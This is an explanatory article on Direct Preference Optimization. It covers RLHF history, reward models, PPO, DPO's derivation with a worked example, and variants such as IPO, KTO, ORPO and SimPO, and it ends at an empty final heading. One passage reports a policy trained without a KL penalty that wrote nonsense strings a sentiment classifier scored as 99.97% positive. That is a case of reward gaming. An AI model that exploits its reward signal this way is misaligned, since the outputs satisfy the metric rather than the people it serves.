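# Direct Preference Optimization and the claim that pretrained models already encode human preferences

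## How language models were tuned to human preferences before DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two answers is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a more direct way to achieve the goal of an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a separate network on such judgements to score answers, then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO needs only the language model, a frozen copy of that model from before this training, and one classification loss over the same judgements.

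The DPO paper's subtitle is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". Some later researchers go further and claim that a model trained only to predict text already encodes much of what people prefer. Judging that claim requires knowing what such a model is and what RLHF added to it.

### What a pretrained model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, so that the tokens that really do come next get high probabilities. The probability of a whole text $s$ of $k$ tokens is the product of these predictions:

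$$p_\theta(s)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}p_\theta(s_t\mid s_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $s_t$ the token at position $t$, and $s_{<t}$ the tokens before it. Training minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(s)$ over the corpus. It needs no human labels, because the text already contains the tokens the model learns to predict.

Next-token prediction teaches a model a great deal. Sharma, one of DPO's inventors, illustrates this with gaps to fill in his Stanford lecture *The Post-Training Frontier*. Completing "I put ___ fork down on the table" takes syntax. Another example is a film review whose writer got nothing from two hours in the cinema except the popcorn and the drink, and which ends "The movie was ___". To fill that gap, a model has to work out whether the writer liked the film, so it learns something about human approval from next-token prediction alone.

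The objective does not indicate which texts the model should imitate. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A model should be able to recognise the misconception, but it should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Likewise, a coding assistant should recognise common bugs but write code like the rare good examples in its training data.

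*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) measured how truthfully the models of that time answered 817 questions that some people answer wrongly. The best model, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The 58% understates GPT-3's truthfulness on ordinary questions, because the researchers selected 437 of the questions by filtering out those it consistently got right. Changing the wording of the prompt also changed GPT-3's truthfulness considerably, but barely changed the share of answers that were both true and informative.

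Sometimes a pretrained model does not answer at all. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. It produced three more writing assignments. As a continuation of the text this is quite reasonable, because writing assignments often come in lists. As help it is useless. (The researchers picked the prompt to make the point, but not the output.)

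### History of the method, 2017 to 2022

The remedy came from work on games and robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots without showing them the score. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. A network learned a reward function from these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm maximised it. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method was useful because people can often recognise the behaviour they want even when they can't demonstrate it or write a formula for it.

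*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied the idea to text, using a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Five thousand comparisons were enough to make the model continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and labellers preferred the tuned model's text to the original model's in 88% and 86% of cases, respectively. Summarisation went less well, as the tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers still preferred these summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick way to rule out errors.

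Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to GPT-3, using a wide range of instructions, and called the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. They also preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method became standard, and DPO was designed to shorten it.

### Example answers and preference pairs

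RLHF usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model continues its next-token training on those answers. This is enough to make the model answer a prompt instead of continuing its text.

Training a model to imitate written answers has limits. Good answers are expensive to write, and people do not always write good ones. Some requests, such as one for a story about a dog and her pet grasshopper, have no correct answer to imitate. The loss also treats all wrong tokens alike, even though some mistakes are worse than others. In Sharma's example, calling the fantasy series *Avatar* a "musical" is a worse mistake than calling it an "adventure" show. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an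 ideal one.

The next stage collects comparisons. The SFT model produces two answers to a prompt $x$, and a person picks one. The preferred answer is usually written $y_w$ (winner) and the rejected one $y_l$ (loser), and the triple $(x, y_w, y_l)$ is called a preference pair. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs.

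Ziegler and colleagues tried asking labellers for numerical scores instead of comparisons, but two good labellers would often use the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model changed. Comparisons are noisy too. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. These datasets also reflect a narrower group than the term "human preferences" suggests. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned their model to about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers.

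### The reward model

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number for each answer, and the data contain only choices. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the two. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the difference in scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

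The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, as Christiano and colleagues point out. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. Because only the gap matters, adding the same amount to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, and DPO's derivation uses this property.

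To estimate the scores, one trains a network $r_\phi$ with parameters $\phi$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. This means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. The loss is large when the network scores the rejected answer above the preferred one, and it approaches zero as the preferred answer pulls ahead.

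The reward model is a language model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next token. The new one is a linear layer that maps that state (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter Llama model) to a single score. Training on preference pairs then adjusts the whole network. This matters for the claim about pretraining because every layer except the last comes from the language model, and the preference pairs only modify it.

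Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters even for their largest policy, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. In a test of how well such reward models generalise, the models predicted the choices of the labellers who supplied their training data with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%. Accuracy could not have been much higher, given how often the labellers disagreed with one another.

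### Maximising the reward without drifting

In the last stage the language model, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, learns to produce answers with high scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]}_{\text{average score}}\;-\;\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]}_{\text{drift}}\Big)$$

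The first term is the average score of answers that the policy itself writes to prompts from the dataset. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved by averaging $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own answers. The weight $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to the reference model. If the policy has made an answer ten times as likely as the reference model did, that answer's penalty is $\beta\times 2.3$, which its score has to offset.

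The penalty exists because a reward model is reliable only on answers resembling those it learned from. When Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy without the penalty, using an automatic sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy ended up writing strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% likely to be positive. The penalty also helps keep answers varied, since the policy might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring reply.

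Even with the KL penalty, plain RLHF lowered InstructGPT's scores on several public benchmarks, and a larger $\beta$ did not fully restore them. Mixing some pretraining text into the training worked better.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot maximise this objective directly, since an answer is a string of discrete sampled tokens and no gradient passes through the sampling. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial and error, and the usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). In each round the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the drift penalty. Another network, the critic, predicts how much reward each answer will earn from any given token onwards. The difference between the reward and the prediction gives the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better than expected the token at position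 $t$ turned out. PPO then changes the policy so as to increase

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(q_t\hat{A}_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(q_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],\qquad q_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the token chosen, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the answer so far, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it stood when it wrote the answers. The clip function keeps $q_t$ between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.1 or 0.2. Suppose a token did better than expected and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Raising its probability improves the objective until it reaches 1.2 times the old value, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain, so the policy moves in small steps. Clipping limits each step and the KL penalty limits the whole journey. After the update the policy has to write fresh answers, and the round starts again.

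### What made the pipeline costly

PPO uses four models: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. In *Efficient RLHF*, Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) put its memory use at more than three times that of SFT. They estimated 220 GB for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and did not run the full version because of the expense. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, call this the "Four-Model Bottleneck".

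Small sets of add-on weights (LoRA adapters) can reduce the memory needed. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) loaded one full model and used adapters to represent the other three. Santacroce and colleagues used adapters to reduce memory use to 68 GB, but then found that sampling was slow. Of the 18.8 seconds that each training example took, 17.2 were spent running the models and 1.5 updating the weights.

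The critic still slowed PPO training in 2026. In timings from *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a PPO step took 582 seconds, including 151 seconds to update the critic. Freezing the critic cut the step to 421 seconds, but training it beforehand took 901 GPU-hours.

This training could also be hard to get right. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end up at quite different distances from the reference model, so in some experiments they used a controller to adjust $\beta$ during training. In Santacroce and colleagues' tests on StackExchange questions, PPO models often learned to repeat their answers. The standard adapter version of PPO did slightly worse than plain SFT on those questions, though it did better on average across four datasets.

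A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model therefore kept writing fluent English but was trained to produce text that people would rate as low as possible. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the model soon wrote only that. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem after it finished.

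RLHF took little computation compared with pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported 3,640 petaflop/s-days for pretraining GPT-3 and 60 for the RLHF run on top of it, which is under 2%. But RLHF needed a lot of memory, sampling was slow, and training was fragile. These problems most affected people without the support of a large laboratory.

### Two questions the pipeline leaves open

The reward model and the policy are both language models, usually start from the same weights, and learn about human preferences only from the same pairs, so keeping both looks wasteful. Ziegler and colleagues tried to merge them into one network with two output layers, but failed because they had far less data for the reward (at most 60,000 labels) than for the policy (two million sampled answers). They also gave a formula for the ideal policy under a known reward, but used it only to check how close PPO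 had come to it. Their work left open whether the separate reward model could be dropped.

The other question is how much of what humans prefer a model learns from the labels and how much it already has from pretraining. For the style tasks, 5,000 comparisons worked about as well as 20,000. InstructGPT often followed instructions about code and in languages other than English, although both were rare in its tuning data. Results like these fit the idea that tuning mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining, but they fit equally well with the idea that these preferences were easy to learn.

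## How DPO turns preference tuning into one classification loss

DPO keeps RLHF's objective and its Bradley-Terry model of human choices, but trains the policy directly on preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues started from a formula that gives the best policy for any reward, and rearranged it to give a reward for any policy. They then substituted that expression into the reward model's loss, so that minimizing the loss trains the policy itself.

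The derivation below uses an example small enough to check by hand. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so it most often writes the answer people like least. Beta is 1.

### The best policy for a known reward

The formulas below leave out the prompt $x$, so $\pi(y)$ stands for $\pi(y\mid x)$ and $r(y)$ for $r(x,y)$. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective is to find the policy that maximises

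$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]$$

In the example, the unchanged reference model gets an average reward of 0.7 and no penalty. Always answering C gets a reward of 2 but a penalty of $\log(1/0.2)=1.609$, which leaves 0.391. Under this objective, always giving the highest-reward answer is worse than not training at all, and the best policy lies between the two.

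To find it, divide the objective by $-\beta$, which turns the maximisation into a minimisation, and move the reward inside the logarithm by writing $r/\beta$ as $\log\exp(r/\beta)$:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

The denominator takes each reference probability and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. If these products added up to 1, the whole expression would be a KL divergence between the policy and the reweighted reference model. They don't. In the example they are 0.5, 0.815 and 1.478, which add up to 2.793. This total is the partition function, written $Z(x)$ because it differs from prompt to prompt:

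$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

Dividing every product by $Z(x)$ gives a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi^*]-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

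$\pi^*$ gives the three answers probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. Its average reward is 1.350 and its penalty is 0.323, for a total of 1.027, which is higher than the total for either earlier candidate. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point. The best policy raises the probability of C from 0.2 to 0.801 with $\beta=0.5$, but only to 0.256 with $\beta=5$.

Ziegler and colleagues already had this formula in 2019, and Rafailov and colleagues cite a 2007 paper on robot control among its sources.

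### Why the formula is no use by itself

With three possible answers, we could use the formula to compute $\pi^*$ and then sample from it. A language model has far too many possible answers for that. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens, and computing $Z(x)$ requires the reference probability and reward of every one.

Estimating $Z(x)$ from a sample of answers also takes a lot of computation, because the sum can depend heavily on answers that the reference model seldom writes. Even in the small example, C contributes more than half of $Z$, although the reference model writes it only one time in five.

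### Solving for the reward

DPO gets round the obstacle by rearranging the formula. Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term measures how much more likely an answer is under the best policy than under the reference model. The second term is still impossible to compute, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

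In the example, the log-ratios are $-1.027$, $-0.027$ and $0.973$. Adding $\log Z=1.027$ to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Even without that constant, the log-ratios are 1 apart, as the rewards are.

The Bradley-Terry model uses only these gaps. Substituting the expression for the reward into it puts $\beta\log Z(x)$ on both sides of a subtraction, where it cancels:

$$P(y_w\succ y_l)=\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big]\Big),\qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

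For C against A, the difference is $0.973-(-1.027)=2$, and $\sigma(2)=0.881$. The rewards of 2 and 0 give the same 88.1% chance that a person prefers C. We can therefore predict people's choices from two language models' probabilities, without a reward model or $Z(x)$.

### The DPO loss

So far $\pi^*$ has been the best policy for a reward that someone already knows. In practice nobody knows the reward, only which answers people picked. DPO therefore replaces $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and adjusts it to make the observed choices as probable as possible:

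$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Bigg[\log\sigma\Bigg(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\Bigg)\Bigg]$$

This is the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline with one substitution. In place of the network's score $r_\phi(y)$ stands

$$\hat r_\theta(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

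which Rafailov and colleagues call the implicit reward. The loss treats each pair as a classification problem with two classes (which answer did the person prefer?), and it is an ordinary differentiable function of the policy's parameters. Gradient descent can minimise it without reinforcement learning, because the answers come from the dataset and the policy does not have to sample any.

The paper's subtitle refers to this substitution. Fitting the policy to the pairs also fits a reward model, and the paper includes a theorem on how general such reward models are. But the reward is based on the log ratio of the probabilities two models give an answer, so it is zero for every answer before training starts.

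$Z(x)$ also cancels for longer rankings, such as those of up to nine answers that InstructGPT's labellers produced. Rafailov and colleagues derive a version of the loss for these using the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. Lambert notes in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, that practitioners use this version far less than the pairwise one.

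### What a training step does

Write $u=\hat r_\theta(y_w)-\hat r_\theta(y_l)$ for the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities contribute to the gradient of $u$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l)-\hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

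In gradient descent, each pair pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, with a strength set by the weight. The weight is close to 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected answer, and close to 0 when it is much higher for the preferred answer.

When training starts, the policy is identical to the reference model, so every log-ratio is zero, the loss is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, and every pair has a weight of one half. This holds however badly the reference model ranks the answers. In the example, the reference model writes A two and a half times as often as C, but both have an implicit reward of zero because the reward measures only how much an answer's probability has changed during training.

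The weights also determine where training settles. Suppose many people compare A with C, and 88.1% of them choose C. At first all votes have equal weight, so probability moves from A to C. As the gap grows, the votes for C lose weight and the votes for A gain it. Once C is ahead by 2, each vote for C has a weight of 0.119 and each vote for A a weight of 0.881. Because 88.1% of the votes are for C and 11.9% are for A, the two pushes now cancel. Training has recovered the gap between the true rewards without using any reward values. The average loss on this comparison has dropped from 0.693 to 0.365, which is the lowest it can go when people disagree this much.

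Without the weight, training can make a model produce repetitive nonsense. Rafailov and colleagues tried unlikelihood training, an older method that raises the log-probability of preferred answers and lowers that of rejected ones. When they asked the resulting model to summarise Reddit posts, it wrote a few words and then repeated "when" dozens of times. They attribute this to the fact that nothing limits how far the method can lower an answer's log-probability.

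Even with the weight, the loss depends only on the gap between two answers. If no pair in the data includes B, the loss determines the ratio of C to A, which should be 2.96, but not the probability of B. A policy with probabilities 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529 for A, B and C has the same loss as one with 0.025, 0.900 and 0.075, which nearly always answers B. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that a related loss has infinitely many minimisers when the data leave some answers out. PPO's penalty would increase if the policy drifted towards B, because it averages over the policy's own answers. DPO's loss has no such term. Training can even make the preferred answer less likely, an effect called likelihood displacement.

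### The procedure

In practice, DPO training goes as follows.

1. Choose the reference model. This should be the SFT model that wrote the answers in the preference pairs. If that model isn't available, fine-tune another one on the preferred answers and use the result, so that the answers in the data are at least ones the reference model might write.
2. Obtain preference pairs. In the original recipe, the reference model writes two answers to each prompt and people choose between them. Reusing a public dataset is cheaper.
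3. Run the reference model once over the dataset and store its log-probability for each answer.
4. Make a copy of the reference model to serve as the policy. For each batch, compute the policy's log-probabilities for both answers, form the gap $u$, and take a gradient step on $-\log\sigma(u)$.

The core of the fourth step takes about five lines of code. The preferences in the second step often don't come from humans. Lambert reports in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that most modern DPO training uses pairs labelled by a strong language model.

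Rafailov and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for summarisation. They used batches of 64 pairs and raised the learning rate gradually to $10^{-6}$ over the first 150 steps. The paper appeared in May 2023, but according to Lambert, it took others until that autumn to find data and settings that worked, including learning rates that seemed surprisingly low. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives $5\times10^{-7}$ as the default learning rate for a model with 8 billion parameters.

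A beta of 0.1 allows much larger changes than the three-answer example suggests. If 88.1% of people prefer C to A, the gap in implicit reward has to be 2, so the gap in log-ratios has to be $2/\beta$. With $\beta=1$, the ratio of C's probability to A's grows by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. With $\beta=0.1$, it grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. A factor this large can come from small changes to many tokens, because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens. If both answers are 200 tokens long, and C's log-probability rises by 10 while A's falls by 10, the probability of a typical token changes by only about 5%.

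### What it costs beside PPO

PPO needs four models in memory, while DPO needs only the model being trained and a fixed reference model. Storing the reference model's log-probabilities before training removes it from memory, which Lambert says halves peak memory use. Training is then close to ordinary fine-tuning on two answers at a time.

DPO also avoids generating text during training, a step that slowed PPO badly in Santacroce and colleagues' tests. Someone still has to generate and label the answers, but only once, before training, and many runs can reuse them. The comparison with reinforcement learning has shifted somewhat since 2023. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists several newer reinforcement learning algorithms, such as GRPO, that need less memory than PPO because they work without a critic.

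These savings leave engineers with less control over training. In PPO, they can track how far the policy drifts and adjust the penalty during the run, as Ziegler and colleagues did. In DPO, beta and the dataset fix the target before training begins. Training never samples answers from the policy, so nothing corrects the policy if its answers start to differ from those in the data.

### Certain preferences and IPO

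DPO's derivation assumes that people choose according to Bradley-Terry rewards. It also requires paired answers and a reference model. Researchers have since dropped each of these requirements in turn.

Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle. This is a weakness of both DPO and RLHF, since both assume the model holds. Azar and colleagues prove that the two methods still have the same optimal policy when the assumption fails, as long as a best-fitting reward function exists.

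Azar and colleagues' objection concerns preferences that look certain. If everyone prefers C to A, Bradley-Terry can match this only with an infinite gap in reward, which overwhelms the KL penalty whatever the value of beta. The optimal policy then gives A zero probability. Preferences in a dataset often look certain even when people disagree, because each pair may have only one label, and a single vote for C looks unanimous. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF has less of this problem in practice because its reward model never fits the data perfectly, so its scores stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

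They trace the problem to the scale on which both methods measure success. Under Bradley-Terry, both in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. On that scale, improving from a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% is worth about as much as improving from 50% to 91%. Identity preference optimization (IPO) maximises the plain probability of winning instead, under the same KL penalty. Its loss is

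$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap in log-ratios widens. IPO's loss is smallest when the gap equals $1/(2\beta)$ and rises again beyond that.

Suppose the data for the three answers consist of one vote for C over B, one for B over A and one for C over A. DPO pushes the probability of C towards 1 for every value of $\beta$. IPO with $\beta=1$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.382, 0.320 and 0.298, a modest shift from the reference model. With $\beta=0.1$, it gives C a probability of 0.946. Azar and colleagues trained small policies on votes of this pattern and found the same contrast between DPO and IPO.

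They also tested four answers with partly circular preferences. One answer beat each of the others 75% of the time. Another beat one rival 99% of the time but lost to the other two 75% of the time. With $\beta=0.1$, IPO favored the first and DPO the second, because the log-odds of one near-certain win outweighed two likely losses. These experiments show clearly how the losses differ, but they involve three or four abstract actions, and the paper left tests on language models to later work.

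### Single ratings and KTO

Pairs are a rather unnatural form of feedback. Users of a chatbot are more likely to give one answer a thumbs up or down than to compare two. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), the method that Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced, learns from such single ratings. It takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. The loss is

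$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\lambda_y-v(y)\big]$$

$$v(y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\beta z_0\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is desirable}\\[2pt]\lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta z_0-\hat r_\theta(y)\big)&\text{if }y\text{ is undesirable}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for desirable answers and $\lambda_U$ for undesirable ones. The implicit reward is the same as in DPO. In place of a rejected answer, the comparison point is $z_0$, the policy's overall KL divergence from the reference model. If the policy makes a good answer likelier by some crude change that also shifts everything else, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves.

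Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling, so KTO uses a biased estimate that takes little compute. It matches each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ handle unbalanced data. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting good answers 10 to 15 times as heavily as bad ones when there are ten bad answers for every good one. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, they discarded up to 90% of the good answers, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs.

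KTO also did well when the researchers split existing pairs into single ratings, discarding the information about which answers belonged together. A 7-billion-parameter model tuned on a public preference dataset scored 53.5% on mathematical word problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. KTO still scored 50.0% when the researchers kept only one answer for each prompt. The gap between KTO and DPO was much smaller on two of the three other benchmarks, and the two methods did not differ significantly among the older Pythia models. Even so, pairing seems to matter less than the derivation of DPO suggests.

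One reason may be that KTO nearly ignores examples with a very high or very low implicit reward. If an answer labeled good has a very low implicit reward, it may be mislabeled, and ignoring it reduces noise. But it may instead be a hard example that the model needs to learn from, and Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO can underfit by ignoring such examples.

They also show that DPO's best policy can favour the answer that most people reject. Suppose that 60% of people prefer C to A in the three-answer example. DPO multiplies the ratio of C to A by $0.6/0.4=1.5$, which raises it from 0.4 to 0.6, so the policy still produces A more often than C. A KTO update would move the policy further towards C. RLHF has the same ideal policy as DPO, because both methods balance a slight preference against the penalty for moving away from the reference model, so this is not an error in DPO.

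### Dropping the reference model: ORPO and SimPO

The reference model takes up memory and usually requires a separate round of SFT. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024) combines SFT and preference tuning in a single stage. When Hong, Lee and Thorne used SFT to train a 350-million-parameter model on preferred answers only, the rejected answers also became more likely, at a similar rate, because SFT teaches a general style but doesn't discourage bad examples of it.

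Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty for this to the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log p_\theta(y_w)+\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w)}{1-p_\theta(y_w)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l)}{1-p_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right]$$

The first term is SFT on the preferred answer. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, increases the odds of the preferred answer relative to those of the rejected one. *RainbowPO* (2024) makes explicit that $p_\theta(y)$ is $\pi_\theta(y)^{1/|y|}$, the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. If $p_\theta(y)$ were the probability of the whole answer, it would be so small that the odds would be practically equal to it.

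The evidence for ORPO is mixed. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, Hong and colleagues' ORPO-trained version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model won 11.33% of comparisons, and Zephyr-beta, a DPO-trained version of the same base model, won 10.99%. Each figure is uncertain by about one percentage point, so the two are effectively tied, though ORPO needed only one training stage. In Ethayarajh and colleagues' tests, ORPO scored 36.5% on the mathematical word problems, below both DPO and the SFT model it started from (39.0%).

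*SimPO* (2024) starts from a mismatch in DPO. The implicit reward measures change since the reference model, but when the model writes an answer, only its current probabilities count. Suppose training has raised C from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowered A from 0.5 to 0.4. The implicit reward now ranks C above A, as it should, yet the model still writes A more often. Simple preference optimization (SimPO) therefore scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, with no reference model:

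$$s_\theta(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y),\qquad\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta s_\theta(y_w)-\beta s_\theta(y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big]$$

Dividing by length stops long answers from scoring worse just because they contain more tokens. With the margin $\gamma>0$, a preferred answer must score higher than the rejected one by a set amount before the model predicts even a 50% chance that it wins. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) points out that, with this score, the ranking enforced in training matches the ranking by likelihood when the model generates text.

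In SimPO, $\beta$ only scales the difference between scores, as *MDPO* (2025) explains, and no longer sets how strongly the loss penalises drift from a starting model. Nothing in the loss keeps the policy near its starting point, so the learning rate and the length of training have to limit the drift. The link to RLHF's objective also changes. If the reference model gave every answer the same probability, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would drop out of DPO's loss, but the KL penalty would then favour varied answers over answers like the SFT model's.

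SLiC-HF compared answers without a reference model shortly before DPO appeared. Lambert thinks both luck and effectiveness explain why it didn't catch on. He also thinks the choice among the many later variants of DPO matters far less than the base model and the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues likewise conclude that no single loss is best in every setting.

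## What DPO training changes inside a language model

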